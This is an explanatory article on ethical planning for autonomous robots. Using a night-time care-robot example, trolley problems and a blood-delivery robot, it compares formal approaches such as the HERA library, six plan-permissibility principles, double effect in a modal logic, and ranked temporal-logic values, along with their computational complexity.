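# Ethical planning for autonomous robots: how the main formal approaches work and how they compare

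## What ethical planning asks of a robot, and how approaches can be compared

Ethical planning is the problem of getting a robot to choose a sequence of actions that reaches its goal and is also morally acceptable, or as good as possible by a stated set of values. It draws on two older fields. Automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence, provides methods for working out a course of action in advance. In machine ethics, philosophers and computer scientists try to make machines act on moral considerations. Researchers mostly have in mind everyday robots, such as hospital carts and household helpers, that face small moral problems like whether to wake someone or whose request to handle first.

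### A small planning problem

Suppose a care robot is in a kitchen at two in the morning. A resident is asleep in the next room, behind a closed door with squeaky hinges, and her doctor has ordered a dose of painkillers for this hour. A planner describes the situation with five true-or-false facts: the robot is in the bedroom, the robot holds the pills, the door is open, the resident is awake, and the resident has had her dose. A state assigns true or false to each fact, so there are 2⁵ = 32 states. All five facts are false at the start, and the goal is any state in which the resident has had her dose.

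Actions lead from one state to the next. Each has preconditions, which must hold before the robot can carry it out, and effects, which hold afterwards.

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Take the pills | Robot in the kitchen, hands empty | Robot holds the pills |
| Open the door | Robot in the kitchen, door closed | Door open, resident awake |
| Go in | Robot in the kitchen, door open | Robot in the bedroom |
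| Give the pills | Robot in the bedroom with the pills, resident awake | Resident has had her dose, robot's hands empty |
| Wait | None | None |

A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to a state where the goal holds. Five actions can be arranged into 625 four-step sequences, but only two reach the goal. One is take, open, go in, give, and the other swaps the first two steps.

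A robot that scores each action only by its immediate effect can reject a good plan or accept a harmful one. Suppose that losing sleep lowers the resident's well-being by 2 points and that the dose spares her pain worth 10. The robot will compare opening the door (minus 2) with waiting (0) and hold the pills until morning, even though the whole plan scores plus 8. The same robot could set a pill bottle on a low table and then leave the room, because neither action harms anyone by itself, but together they are dangerous in a flat with a toddler.

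Stenseke (2023) makes the same point in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* with the example of a salad bar. Someone who picks every ingredient that tastes good by itself ends up with sun-dried tomatoes on pineapple. The value of a combination, such as a plan, does not follow from the values of its parts.

Some moral standards don't require evaluating the plan as a whole. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022) defines a plan as permissible for a deontologist if it contains no inherently bad action, which a program can check step by step. For a utilitarian, the plan must end in a state at least as good as every other reachable state, which can't be checked from any single step. A test of the final state also misses pain that begins and ends during the plan, unless some fact records it. Even a step-by-step rule is better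 applied before the robot sets off, because a robot that finds a forbidden step halfway through may already have woken the resident and would then leave her without her pills.

### Checking, comparing and finding

Researchers use "ethical planning" for three different tasks. The first is checking whether a finished plan meets a moral standard. The second is comparing two plans to determine whether one is better, they are tied, or they cannot be ranked. The third is finding the best plan when none is given.

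A program that does one of these well may be useless for another. A checker depends on some other program to supply plans, and rejecting ten of them doesn't show whether an eleventh would pass. It may also reject every plan, including the plan of doing nothing, because deciding not to act is also a moral choice. A ranking always gives the robot a plan to follow, even if that plan is only the least bad one available.

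Finding the best plan is hard because it means showing that nothing better exists. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) describes a route through 24,978 places in Sweden that Keld Helsgaun found in March 2003. Its length was easy to calculate, but proving that no shorter route existed took another fourteen months and computing work equal to about 85 years on a single machine.

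### The moral theories behind the frameworks

A consequentialist judges a plan by its consequences. Utilitarianism, the best-known version, adds up everyone's well-being and prefers the largest total. For the night robot, 8 is greater than 0, so the door should open. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) list the difficulties with calculating such totals: how far ahead to follow the consequences, how to measure well-being, and whether it is appropriate to add up such measurements at all.

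Deontologists judge actions by rules, duties and rights. If the resident has asked for quiet until six, a deontologist may hold that the robot should keep out even if the resident is in pain. Rules are harder to program than they look, because every exception makes a rule longer and two rules can conflict. Deontologists also care about intentions. To a Kantian, a man who tries to mislead a colleague about the way to work but gives the right directions by mistake has still done wrong. A framework that only labels actions as bad or not bad leaves out intentions.

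The doctrine of double effect combines the two outlooks. For actions with both good and bad effects, it permits harm as a side effect of pursuing a sufficiently good aim, but not as a means to that aim. In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) wrote the doctrine in a formal logic and sketched how to attach it to a planner.

In the night robot's plan, waking the resident is a means, because she must be awake to take her pills and a later step depends on it. If the robot only had to leave the pills on her bedside table, waking her with the same squeal of hinges would be a side effect. Read literally, the doctrine could permit disturbing her in the second case while forbidding it in the first, where the disturbance does her some good. Anyone who finds this absurd will probably deny that waking someone for her own medicine is a harm. The person who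 writes the robot's list of harms has to decide that without guidance from the doctrine.

Pluralists hold that several values or duties matter and that none of them reduces to the others. The philosopher W. D. Ross, who gave the classic account, recognised seven kinds of duty. When duties conflict, the one that matters more in that situation prevails. Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit (2024), in *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, illustrate this with a cake that someone has promised not to touch and a starving child who could eat it. The promise is a reason not to give the child the cake, but the child's hunger is a stronger reason to do so. Ross left the weighing to moral intuition, but a robot needs something explicit, such as numerical weights or a fixed order of importance.

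These labels cover a lot of variety. *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems* (Woodgate and Ajmeri, 2022) reviewed 60 papers and sorted the principles into a tree with 25 nodes. It found a significant amount of research that invokes deontology or consequentialism without specifying which kind. A planner needs exact definitions to run, so they matter more here than the name of the theory.

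### Where the robot's morality comes from

In a top-down design, people write the rules or values in a formal language and the machine applies them. In a bottom-up design, the machine learns from examples of human judgement or behaviour. Hybrid designs mix the two.

Alcaraz and colleagues describe a trade-off between using symbols written by people and using learning. Hand-written symbols have a clear meaning, and people can follow the resulting decisions, but the designers themselves have to foresee every circumstance that might matter. Learning spares them this work. Delphi, a neural network trained on ethical judgements in everyday language, handles new situations impressively well, but it is unclear what moral information such a system has learned. In GenEth, an early hybrid of the two approaches, experts name the morally relevant features of a domain and resolve a set of dilemmas, and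 a learning program then derives a general principle about which features outweigh which.

As of 2020, the field strongly favoured written rules. Tolmeijer and colleagues collected 49 papers describing 48 ethical machines. Most of the designs were top-down, and a little under a quarter were hybrids. They classed fifteen papers as deontological, nine as consequentialist and two as particularist, which means judging case by case without universal principles. None relied purely on virtue ethics, the theory that starts from good character, presumably because nobody knows how to program it. Nearly three in four proposals did not target a particular domain. The survey predates the use of large language models in the field. It also counts designs, many of them sketches, so it shows which approaches researchers found natural to write down without testing whether they work on a robot.

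Formal work on planning itself falls roughly into eight approaches. The simplest checks a finished plan against moral principles. Linear temporal logic, a language for statements about sequences of states, lets a designer state values over time and rank them by importance. Answer set programming, a style of logic programming, uses separate modules for the facts, what is good and what is right. Defeasible logic uses rules that exceptions or stronger rules can override. CP-nets, or conditional preference networks, represent moral priorities as a graph. Some robots simulate the consequences of their possible actions and rank them. Markov decision processes add probabilities, and researchers have extended them to cases where moral theories disagree. In the newest approach, a language model drafts ethical rules for a planner to use.

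### Three measures

These approaches can't be ranked by how often they give the right moral answer, because there is no agreed list of right answers. Tolmeijer and colleagues review the possible sources for one: popular opinion varies between cultures and once accepted slavery, experts in ethics disagree with one another, and the law doesn't cover most everyday conduct, including most lies. Stenseke noted in 2023 that machine ethics had no benchmarks of its own, either general or domain-specific. The approaches can still be compared on what a designer can state in them, how much computing they take, and how well people understand them.

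The first of these is expressiveness, which concerns what moral distinctions a formal language can state and how briefly it can state them. The frameworks differ on seven such distinctions.

| Distinction | What someone might want to tell the night robot |
|---|---|
| Time | Close the door right after going in; closing it at dawn does not count |
| Exceptions | Let her sleep, unless a doctor has ordered a dose for that hour |
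| Relative importance | Her safety comes before her sleep |
| Means or side effect | Noise on the way is tolerable; rousing her on purpose is not |
| Degree | Ten lost minutes of sleep are better than two lost hours |
| Uncertainty | The hinges wake her four times out of five |
| Several moral theories | The plan passes on consequentialist grounds and fails on deontological ones |

A language for ranking states should be concise, because thirty true-or-false facts make more than a billion states, too many for a designer to rank one by one. A good language produces the ranking from a few sentences, though it is usually weaker in some other respect. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) presents a temporal-logic framework that can express the rule that in cold weather the robot must close an outside door immediately after opening it. Grandi and colleagues concede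 that the framework is weaker on values that a plan can satisfy to a degree, rather than fully or not at all.

Tractability concerns how fast the computing effort grows as the problem gets larger. Computer scientists measure effort by counting operations, because the count for a given method doesn't depend on the machine's speed. They call a problem tractable if that count grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. The number of operations needed to list every plan grows much faster. The night robot has five actions, which allow about ten million sequences of ten steps and about 95 trillion of twenty. At a million sequences a second, listing the ten-step sequences takes about ten seconds and listing the twenty-step ones takes about three years.

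Four classes of yes-or-no questions come up again and again:

- P holds the tractable ones. Does this plan deliver the dose? A computer steps through the plan and looks at the final state.
- NP holds questions where a yes has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Is there a plan of at most twenty steps that delivers the dose and leaves the neighbours asleep? Such a plan may be hard to find, but it is its own proof.
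- In co-NP a no has the short proof. Does every plan of at most twenty steps wake the neighbours? One quiet plan shows that the answer is no, whereas a yes means ruling out all of them.
- PSPACE holds questions that a computer can answer with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Trying every setting of thirty switches takes over a billion steps, but the computer only has to remember the current setting.

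PSPACE contains the other three classes. A problem is "complete" for a class if it is among the hardest in that class, so that a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Planning with no small limit on the number of steps is PSPACE-complete, because the shortest plan can be too long to serve as a short proof that a plan exists. For example, the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between three pegs, takes over a billion moves with thirty discs.

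Grandi and colleagues proved that comparing two given plans by ranked values is in P, while deciding whether any better plan exists is PSPACE-complete. Ordinary planning is already PSPACE-complete, so adding moral values in their framework does not make the problem's complexity class harder. The difficulty comes from searching through possible plans.

Nobody has proved that NP is harder than P. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the theory blog Computational Complexity, calls this the biggest open problem in mathematics now that the Riemann hypothesis has a proof, and advises readers not to expect AI to settle it soon. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their AI models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) describes as the idea that some problems can be solved only by trying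 nearly every possible answer. In November both companies released proofs of an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, which had been considered a warm-up for P ≠ NP itself since the late 1970s, according to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Neither result settles P versus NP, and the classes still sort problems by difficulty, but it is now riskier to assume that an "intractable" problem can be solved only by exhaustive search.

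Complexity classes also describe the worst case, so it is easy to conclude too much from them. Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible, which is hard to dispute if "perfect" means finding the best answer to every problem that could arise under a moral theory. But this limit doesn't matter for a robot with five facts and five actions, and designers of bigger systems can often settle for a plan that is good enough. A problem's class still helps a designer judge whether a method that works in a flat is likely to work in a hospital.

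Interpretability, the last measure, covers whether a nurse can read the robot's rules and say what they mean, whether she can write a new one that does what she intends, and whether she can understand why the robot opened the door last night. A framework may do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, the rule "whenever the door is open, it must be closed one step later" is easy to read, but a nurse could easily write it without noticing that it permanently keeps the night robot out of the bedroom, because going in takes a step during which the door stays open.

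A single decision can be easier to explain than the full set of rules behind it. In *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020), a plan that involves a lie fails a moral test, and the fact that lying is bad is enough to explain why. Grandi and colleagues note that when values are strictly ranked, a single value or set of values always determines which of two plans is better, so the robot can name it. They acknowledge that it is much harder to explain briefly why the chosen plan beat all its rivals. They also call the two-plan explanation intuitively understandable to humans, but they infer this from the structure of the ranking and did not test it with people.

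## Checking a finished plan against moral principles

In the simplest approach, an ordinary planner produces a plan and a separate program checks whether a moral principle permits it. The planner doesn't have to change, and the same plan can be checked against several principles. Researchers at the University of Freiburg developed this idea in detail, first for single actions and then for whole plans.

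### HERA: several principles, one action at a time

Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, describe a software library for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents", or HERA. They think a robot should have several moral principles because an action that passes several of them may be acceptable to more people, designers can give different robots different moral outlooks, and the robot can hesitate and ask a person when the principles conflict. Hesitating may lead people to blame the robot more, though. Lindner, in *Felix Lindner Publications*, summarises a pilot study in which 80 people watched a video of a robot explaining a moral dilemma and its decision. People who didn't already know the dilemma tended to blame the robot more for the same action when it expressed uncertainty.

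A HERA model has yes-or-no variables for the available actions and their consequences, and an equation for what brings about each consequence. It also has numbers for how good or bad the actions and consequences are, and a list of what the agent intends. In this framework, one event causes another if both happen and the second would not have happened without the first, which lawyers call a but-for cause.

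In one test case, a care robot tells the unmotivated Mr Smith that it will end up in the junkyard unless he exercises. This is a lie, but he believes it, exercises and becomes healthy. His false belief is worth −1 and his health 5, so the utilitarian principle permits the lie. The principle of double effect forbids it, because the robot uses something bad, the false belief, to make him healthy. HERA also includes a Pareto principle, which forbids an option only if some other option is better in at least one respect and worse in none. It permits both lying and keeping quiet, since lying makes him healthy and keeping quiet avoids the false belief.

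Another case shows a weakness of the but-for test, which is that no action counts as causing the death of a person who is about to die anyway. An overloaded boat is about to sink, and the crew can save three people by throwing the heaviest one into the sea. Double effect as implemented in HERA doesn't forbid this, though one would expect it to. The heaviest person would also drown if the boat sank, so throwing him overboard is not a but-for cause of his death.

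HERA can also represent a robot that is unsure what people value. In a deliberately silly example, the robot doesn't know whether baking a cake is good or bad (1 point either way) or whether killing three people is good or bad (3 points either way). It starts with four equally likely models, one for each combination. It then sees someone praise a cake and someone condemn a death. If people judge correctly 80% of the time, the model in which cakes are good and deaths are bad then has a 64% probability, and the robot's confidence that the utilitarian principle permits baking rises from 50% to 80%. That rise comes entirely from seeing the death condemned, because the deaths are worth more points than the cake and so determine the utilitarian verdict whether cakes are good or bad.

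Lindner and colleagues name two limits of the library. Engineers have to write the causal models by hand, and the models don't explicitly represent people, so a principle can't depend on whether the person harmed also benefits. HERA also evaluates one action at a time, which is not enough for a plan with several steps.

### A number for every action and every fact

Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel applied the idea to automated planning in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (2019) and published an extended version in 2020. Their planning problems resemble the night robot's, except that an action's effects can depend on the circumstances, and some events, such as a trolley rolling forward, happen by themselves at fixed times.

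The moral ingredient is a function u that assigns a number to every action and every fact. A negative number means morally bad, zero means neutral and a positive number means good. The worth of a state is the sum of the numbers of all the facts that hold in it:

u(s) = sum of u(f) over every fact f that holds in s

The worth of a plan's outcome is the worth of its final state. For the night robot's four-step plan, this gives the same 8 points as before.

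The number assigned to an action doesn't have to match those of its effects. For example, a designer can mark lying as bad even if all its effects are good.

With these numbers, Lindner and colleagues define six principles. A plan is permissible according to:

- **Deontology** if no action in it has a negative number.
- **Utilitarianism** if its final state is worth at least as much as every other state the robot could reach.
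- **Do no harm** if every bad fact in the final state would still be there had the robot left out any of its actions, in any combination.
- **The Asimovian principle** if no other course of action would have prevented any bad fact in the final state. The name comes from Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction.
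- **Do no instrumental harm** if no bad fact in the final state is a means to any part of the goal.
- **Double effect** if it meets five conditions: it passes deontology, at least one part of the goal is good, no part of the goal is bad, it passes do no instrumental harm, and its final state is worth more than zero.

Doing nothing always passes the do-no-harm principle, because there are no actions to leave out. It fails the Asimovian principle whenever the robot could have prevented something bad. Any plan that passes the Asimovian principle also passes do-no-harm, because the alternatives the Asimovian principle considers include the same plan with some steps removed.

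### Testing for causes and means

The principles "do no harm" and "do no instrumental harm" both depend on what would have happened if the plan had been different. To find out, the checker changes the plan and runs it again, skipping any later action that has become impossible.

The night robot's plan ends with the resident awake, which is bad. If the checker removes the door-opening step, the robot can't go in or give her the pills, and she stays asleep. The robot therefore caused her to wake, so the plan violates the "do no harm" principle.

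The test for means deletes an effect but keeps the action. Suppose the door opens but the resident stays asleep. The robot can go in but can't give pills to a sleeping person, so she never gets her dose. Waking her is therefore a means, and the plan also fails the principle "do no instrumental harm".

Deleting one effect at a time is not enough to identify every means to a goal. Suppose a robot switches on an electric light and also lights a candle so that someone can see an object in a dark room. The fact "the room is lit" is clearly a means to seeing the object. But if the checker deletes this effect from only one of the two actions, the other action still lights the room. The object becomes invisible only when the checker deletes the effect from both.

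Always deleting every occurrence of an action doesn't work either. Suppose a button turns a lamp on if it is off and off if it is on, and a plan presses it twice. The lamp ends up as it started whether both presses are kept or both are deleted, so the result changes only if a single press is deleted. The checker therefore has to try every combination of occurrences, and for the do-no-harm principle it has to try every combination of actions.

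### The verdicts on two trolley problems

In the philosopher Philippa Foot's trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. A bystander can pull a lever that sends it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one man. In the footbridge version there is no lever, but the bystander can push a big man off a bridge into the trolley's path. He will die, and his body will stop the trolley.

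Lindner and colleagues assign a value of 5 if the five people live and −5 if they die, and a value of 1 if the one man lives and −1 if he dies. The goal is that the five survive. The act of pulling the lever has a value of 0, while the act of pushing the man has a value of −1. In both cases, acting leads to a final state worth 5 − 1 = 4, and doing nothing leads to one worth 1 − 5 = −4.

| Principle | Pull the lever | Push the man | Do nothing (either case) |
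|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | Permissible | Impermissible | Permissible |
| Utilitarianism | Permissible | Permissible | Impermissible |
| Do no harm | Impermissible | Impermissible | Permissible |
| Asimovian principle | Impermissible | Impermissible | Impermissible |
| Do no instrumental harm | Permissible | Impermissible | Permissible |
| Double effect | Permissible | Impermissible | Impermissible |

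The paper doesn't discuss whether deontology, "do no instrumental harm" or double effect permits doing nothing, but its definitions imply a verdict for each. Double effect rejects doing nothing because the final state has negative value. In HERA's table of verdicts, however, double effect doesn't apply to someone who refrains from acting.

Utilitarianism does not distinguish the lever case from the push case, because total utility is the same in both. The Asimovian principle rejects every option in these cases. It does the same in any dilemma where each option harms someone whom another option would have spared, so it can't be used to choose the lesser evil.

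Many people think that pulling the lever is acceptable and pushing the man is not. Deontology, do no instrumental harm and double effect all lead to the same verdicts, but deontology does so only because the designer marked pushing as bad beforehand. Under do no instrumental harm, the checker has to work out whether a death is a means or a side effect. If it deletes the death of the man on the sidetrack, the five still live, so his death is a side effect. In the footbridge case, it deletes the fact that the big man is dead on the track. He is then still on the bridge and the trolley kills the five, so his death counts as a means.

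That last result depends on how the designer wrote the model. "Dead on the track" is a single fact that covers both the man's death and his position. A designer could just as reasonably use two facts, one for where he is and one for whether he is alive. Deleting only his death would then leave a living man on the track, who in the model stops the trolley just as well. His death would no longer be a means, and pushing him would satisfy the principle "do no instrumental harm". Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. A defender of the push can always claim that he needed only the man's body in the way, not the man's death. Double effect would still reject the push, but only because of the −1 for pushing.

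As the model stands, double effect rules out the push because pushing is bad in itself and because the man's death is a means, and a robot can state both reasons. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* builds on three of the six principles to generate such explanations.

### How hard it is to check a plan

The principles differ greatly in how much a checker has to examine.

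| Principle | What the checker has to examine | Complexity of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | Each action in the plan, once | Polynomial (in P) |
| Do no harm | Every combination of actions to leave out | co-NP-complete |
| Do no instrumental harm | Every combination of occurrences of a bad effect | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | The same combinations, plus four quick tests | co-NP-complete |
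| Utilitarianism | Every state the robot could reach | PSPACE-complete |
| Asimovian principle | Every course of action that might prevent a harm | PSPACE-complete |

Checking whether a plan satisfies the do-no-harm principle is in co-NP because any violation has a short proof. The proof consists of one harm and the actions the robot should have left out to avoid it. A computer can check the proof by rerunning the plan without those actions and seeing whether the harm is gone.

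Lindner and colleagues prove that it is also among the hardest problems in co-NP by turning 3SAT, a well-known NP-complete puzzle, into a plan. A 3SAT puzzle is a list of conditions such as "the lamp is on, or the fan is off, or the radio is on", and the task is to decide whether some setting of the switches meets all of them.

Suppose all the switches are off and an alarm is ringing, which is the only harm. The robot's plan is to turn on every switch, check each condition, silence the alarm if all the conditions hold, and finally set the alarm off again. The full plan ends with the alarm ringing. The robot could have avoided this only by skipping the last step and leaving the right switches off, so that all the conditions held. Each way of leaving out switches is one possible answer to the puzzle. The plan therefore breaks do no harm exactly when the puzzle has a solution, and a fast checker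 would solve every such puzzle quickly. (The printed proof contains two slips. The silencing step sets the wrong value, and the last line should call impermissibility NP-hard, not co-NP-hard. The theorem is unaffected.)

The utilitarian proof is shorter. It starts with any difficult planning problem and adds two buttons, each worth one point when pressed. The robot can press the first at any time, but it can press the second only after solving the difficult problem. Pressing the first button and stopping is permissible only if the difficult problem has no solution, since otherwise the robot could have earned two points. Judging this one-step plan is therefore as hard as planning.

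A do-no-harm checker that tries every combination can handle short plans but not long ones. At a million combinations per second, it would check a 20-step plan, which has about a million combinations, in about a second. A 60-step plan would take more than 36,000 years. A cleverer program may be much faster on many plans, but the theorem gives reason to doubt that any program is fast on all of them.

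Finding a plan that passes is a further problem. In *Moral Planning*, a student project at Freiburg, Benninger (2018) built a planner that searches directly for do-no-harm plans. It uses A*, a standard search method that explores the most promising partial plans first, and adds a penalty for each harm that the robot could have avoided by leaving out some of its steps. The planner can't discard a partial plan that causes harm, because a later action might undo the harm. It also has to track the outcome of every version of the plan with some steps left out, and the number of versions doubles with each step. The penalty can also lead the planner to a slightly longer plan than necessary, because the planner may put off exploring a plan that causes harm and then repairs it.

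### Harms that the definitions miss

Under most of these principles, a harm that ends before the final state doesn't count unless the designer adds a fact to record it. Lindner and colleagues suggest adding facts that become true when a harm happens and stay true afterwards. For the night robot, one such fact could be "the resident has woken tonight". This works, but the designer has to think of every temporary harm in advance.

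An older proposal, *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994), doesn't need such facts. It lets a designer write two kinds of constraint. Under a "dont-disturb" constraint, the robot may never make a given condition false if it was true at the start. For example, a software agent asked to free up disk space may not delete files that have no backup, even if it has to refuse the request. A "restore" constraint is weaker. The robot may make the condition false during the plan as long as it is true again by the end, and the robot's goal takes priority if the two conflict.

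Weld and Etzioni's method can detect a possible violation in polynomial time by comparing each effect of an action with each constraint. The check is this simple partly because they assume that only the robot changes the world, so any new harm must be the robot's doing. If something else can also cause harm, such as a trolley that is already rolling, a checker has to work out which harms would have happened anyway.

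The two approaches also treat harms that exist at the start differently. Suppose the resident is lying in a cold draught from an open window, and the robot closes the window and later opens it again. The plan satisfies a dont-disturb constraint against draughts, because the draught was already there. But it fails do no harm, because she would have been warm if the robot had left out the last step. This verdict seems right if the robot reopened the window for no reason, but too strict if it needed to let out smoke.

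Lindner and colleagues found that a plan can pass "do no harm" but fail "do no instrumental harm", even though the second principle looks more lenient because it allows harmful side effects. Their counterexample uses abstract variables, but a story about the night robot has the same structure.

An alarm clock will wake the resident at six, whatever the robot does. Just before the alarm rings, a monitoring system checks her room and records "all normal" if the light is on and she is awake, or if the light is off and she is asleep. The robot's goal is for the system to record "all normal". Just before six, the robot turns on the light, which wakes her.

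This plan passes "do no harm" because the resident would be awake at the end even if the robot had done nothing, since the alarm would have woken her. But it fails "do no instrumental harm" because her waking is a means to the goal. If the light had come on without waking her, the system would have detected that the light was on and she was asleep, and it would not have recorded "all normal". The robot could also have reached its goal by doing nothing. The test doesn't account for this because it removes the waking but leaves the light on.

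### Double effect with beliefs and intentions

In this framework a robot intends only its goal, and the language cannot describe what the robot knows or believes. The version of double effect that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord published in 2017 can express much more about an agent's mental states. They use the deontic cognitive event calculus, a first-order modal logic. It is first-order because its formulas can refer to all or some objects of a kind, and modal because it has operators for mental states and duties. With these operators, a formula can state that a particular agent knows, believes, desires or intends something at a particular time, or ought to do it. The operators can be nested, as in "the nurse knows that the robot intends to open the door".

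In one formal version of the doctrine of double effect, an action passes if the agent has no duty to refrain from it, its net benefit exceeds a chosen threshold, the agent intends at least one good effect and no bad ones, and no bad effect is a means to a good one. The test adds up the benefit at each moment up to a chosen time limit, not just in the final state. It omits a further condition, that the agent would rather not be in the situation at all, because that requires more difficult reasoning about what might have been.

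Govindarajulu and Bringsjord argue that a checker needs separate information about intentions. Suppose two self-driving cars must each hit either a person or a dog, and both hit the dog. One has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. The cars have the same options and assign the same values to the outcomes, but only the car without that intention complies with double effect. A checker also can't work out intentions from values alone. Most people would value winning a million dollars, but few intend to, because they know it is out of reach. In the calculus, intentions can follow from duties. An agent intends to do something if it ought to do it in a situation, believes that it ought to, and knows that it is in that situation.

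Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's test for means removes objects instead of effects. The program takes out every statement that mentions anything involved in the bad effect, then checks whether the good effect still follows. Without the big man there is nothing to stop the trolley, so his death counts as a means. This largely avoids the problem of closeness, because the test removes the man's body along with his death. They admit that the definition is far from perfect and hard to make sense of when the good and bad effects involve the same object. If someone breaks a window with a bat, the test removes both the window and the bat.

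Under a quicker test sketched for ordinary planners, an effect counts as a means if one action in the plan requires it and a later action produces the good effect. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel give a counterexample in a 2018 workshop version of *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*. A robot announces tea, which makes Bob and Alice want some, and then serves Bob before Alice. Serving Bob requires that he wants tea, and Alice gets hers afterwards, so the test wrongly counts Bob's wanting tea as a means to Alice's having some. Deleting the effect gives the right answer, that it isn't a means, because Alice would still get her tea if Bob didn't want any.

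Reasoning in the richer logic takes more computation. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tested it on a lever case and a pushing case with two people in danger instead of five, and the program permitted pulling the lever and rejected the push. Each model had fewer than 40 formulas, and the running times they report add up to just over four seconds. But first-order logic is undecidable, which means no program can determine in every case whether a conclusion follows from a set of statements. A checker for the six principles always finishes, though it may take a very long time. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord are cautiously optimistic, because people who verify software face the same difficulty and often succeed anyway.

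Their method also needs access to the robot's intentions and to what it regards as forbidden. They consider it impossible to verify a system when only its inputs and outputs are visible. Someone could ask such a system what it intends, but would have to trust the answer.

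## Values written in temporal logic and ranked by importance

In 2022, Grandi and colleagues proposed a framework in which a designer writes values and ranks them by importance. These values can concern any moment of a plan, whereas most of the six principles concern its final state. The robot then looks for a plan that no other plan beats. At least one such plan always exists, though it may break some of the values. A checker built on the Asimovian principle, by contrast, can reject everything the robot could do.

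### Statements about time

The values are formulas of linear temporal logic, or LTL, which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for reasoning about programs. Because a robot's plan comes to an end, Grandi and colleagues use the version for finite sequences of states. It adds four operators to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not":

- **Next p** (X p) holds if there is a next moment and p holds then.
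- **p until q** (p U q) holds if q holds now or later, and p holds at every moment before that.
- **Eventually p** (F p) holds if p holds now or later. It is short for "true until p".
- **Always p** (G p) holds if p holds now and at every later moment. It is short for "not eventually not p".

(The printed definition of "always" in the 2022 paper lacks the second "not", so read literally it means "never". *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (2024) has the standard definition.)

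A plan generates a history, which is the sequence of states from the starting state to the state after the last action. Every action has exactly one result, so a plan has exactly one history from a given starting state, and each value is either true or false on that history. The table shows this for the night robot's two four-step plans.

| Value | Formula | Take, open, go in, give | Open, take, go in, give |
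|---|---|---|---|
| The resident gets her dose | F dose | True | True |
| She is never awake | G not awake | False | False |
| The door stays closed until the robot has the pills | (not open) U pills | True | False |
| Whenever the door is open, it is closed one step later | G (if open, then X not open) | False | False |

Both plans end in the same state, so a test of the final state can't distinguish them. They differ on the third value because in the second plan the robot opens the door with empty hands, and the resident lies awake one step longer than she needs to.

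Many everyday values can be written with only "always" or "eventually". In a short workshop version of the paper, Grandi and colleagues give the examples "humans must not be harmed" and "the dog should be taken for a walk". A harm that begins and ends during the plan violates the first value, even without an extra fact to record it.

### When no plan satisfies every value

The night robot can't both give the resident her dose and let her sleep without interruption. Grandi and colleagues call this a moral conflict, meaning that no plan of any length satisfies all the robot's values. They use the term even when some of those values, such as tidiness, aren't obviously moral.

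Conflicts between values differ in what it would take to remove them. This one depends on the starting state and would vanish if the resident had already had her dose. The values "open the closed door at some point" and "she is never awake" conflict from every starting state, because the hinges always squeak and wake her, but oiling the hinges would remove the conflict. Grandi and colleagues call this a physical conflict, since the list of what the robot's actions do serves as its laws of nature. "Always keep the door closed" and "open it at some point" are in logical conflict, and no change to the robot or the flat would reconcile them.

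When a robot's values conflict, it has to set some aside. A contraction is a smaller set of values that some plan satisfies in full. Every plan produces a contraction, the set of values it satisfies, so this definition alone doesn't help the robot choose. A minimal contraction gives up as few values as possible, which can be read in two ways. On the qualitative reading, the robot can't add any value back without losing another. On the quantitative reading, no other contraction contains more values. If one plan satisfies only "keep quiet" and the only other plan satisfies "keep the door closed" and "arrive on time", both contractions are minimal on the qualitative reading, but only the second is minimal on the quantitative reading.

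Neither reading accounts for how important each value is. A robot that must either kill someone or leave a door open gives up one value either way, so both contractions are minimal. Grandi and colleagues therefore sort the values into ranked tiers. They follow the philosopher Isaac Levi, who held that some values serve only to break ties left by more important ones.

To compare two plans, a program starts with the top tier of values. Under the qualitative order, a plan wins if it satisfies every value in that tier that the other satisfies and at least one more. If both satisfy exactly the same values, the program moves down a tier. If each satisfies a value that the other breaks, the comparison stops and the plans are incomparable. Under the quantitative order, the plan that satisfies more values in the tier wins, and if the numbers are equal, the program moves down a tier.

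Counting always gives an answer, but it treats all the values in a tier as equally important. The qualitative order doesn't assume this, but it sometimes leaves the robot without an answer. This may be an advantage in a real dilemma, because the robot could then ask a person.

### The blood-delivery robot

Robots also have goals, which may clash with their values. Grandi and colleagues treat the goals as one more tier and set its rank with a number they call the degree of morality, or morality level. With two tiers of values, the goals rank above both at level 1, between them at level 2 and below both at level 3.

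Their example is a hospital robot that delivers blood and finds a person in its way. It has three actions.

| Action | Effects |
|---|---|
| Ask | The person moves, but the delivery is delayed |
| Sound the horn | The person moves but is annoyed; near the operating theatre, this is also dangerous |
| Move | The robot reaches its destination, if nobody is in the way |

The most important value is never to do anything dangerous, and the next is never to annoy anyone. The robot's two goals are to reach its destination and to reach it without delay. Away from the operating theatre, its two plans compare as follows.

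| Value or goal | Formula | Ask, then move | Horn, then move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never dangerous | G not dangerous | True | True |
| Never annoying | G not annoyed | True | False |
| Reach the destination | F destination | True | True |
| Reach it without delay | F (destination and not delayed) | False | True |

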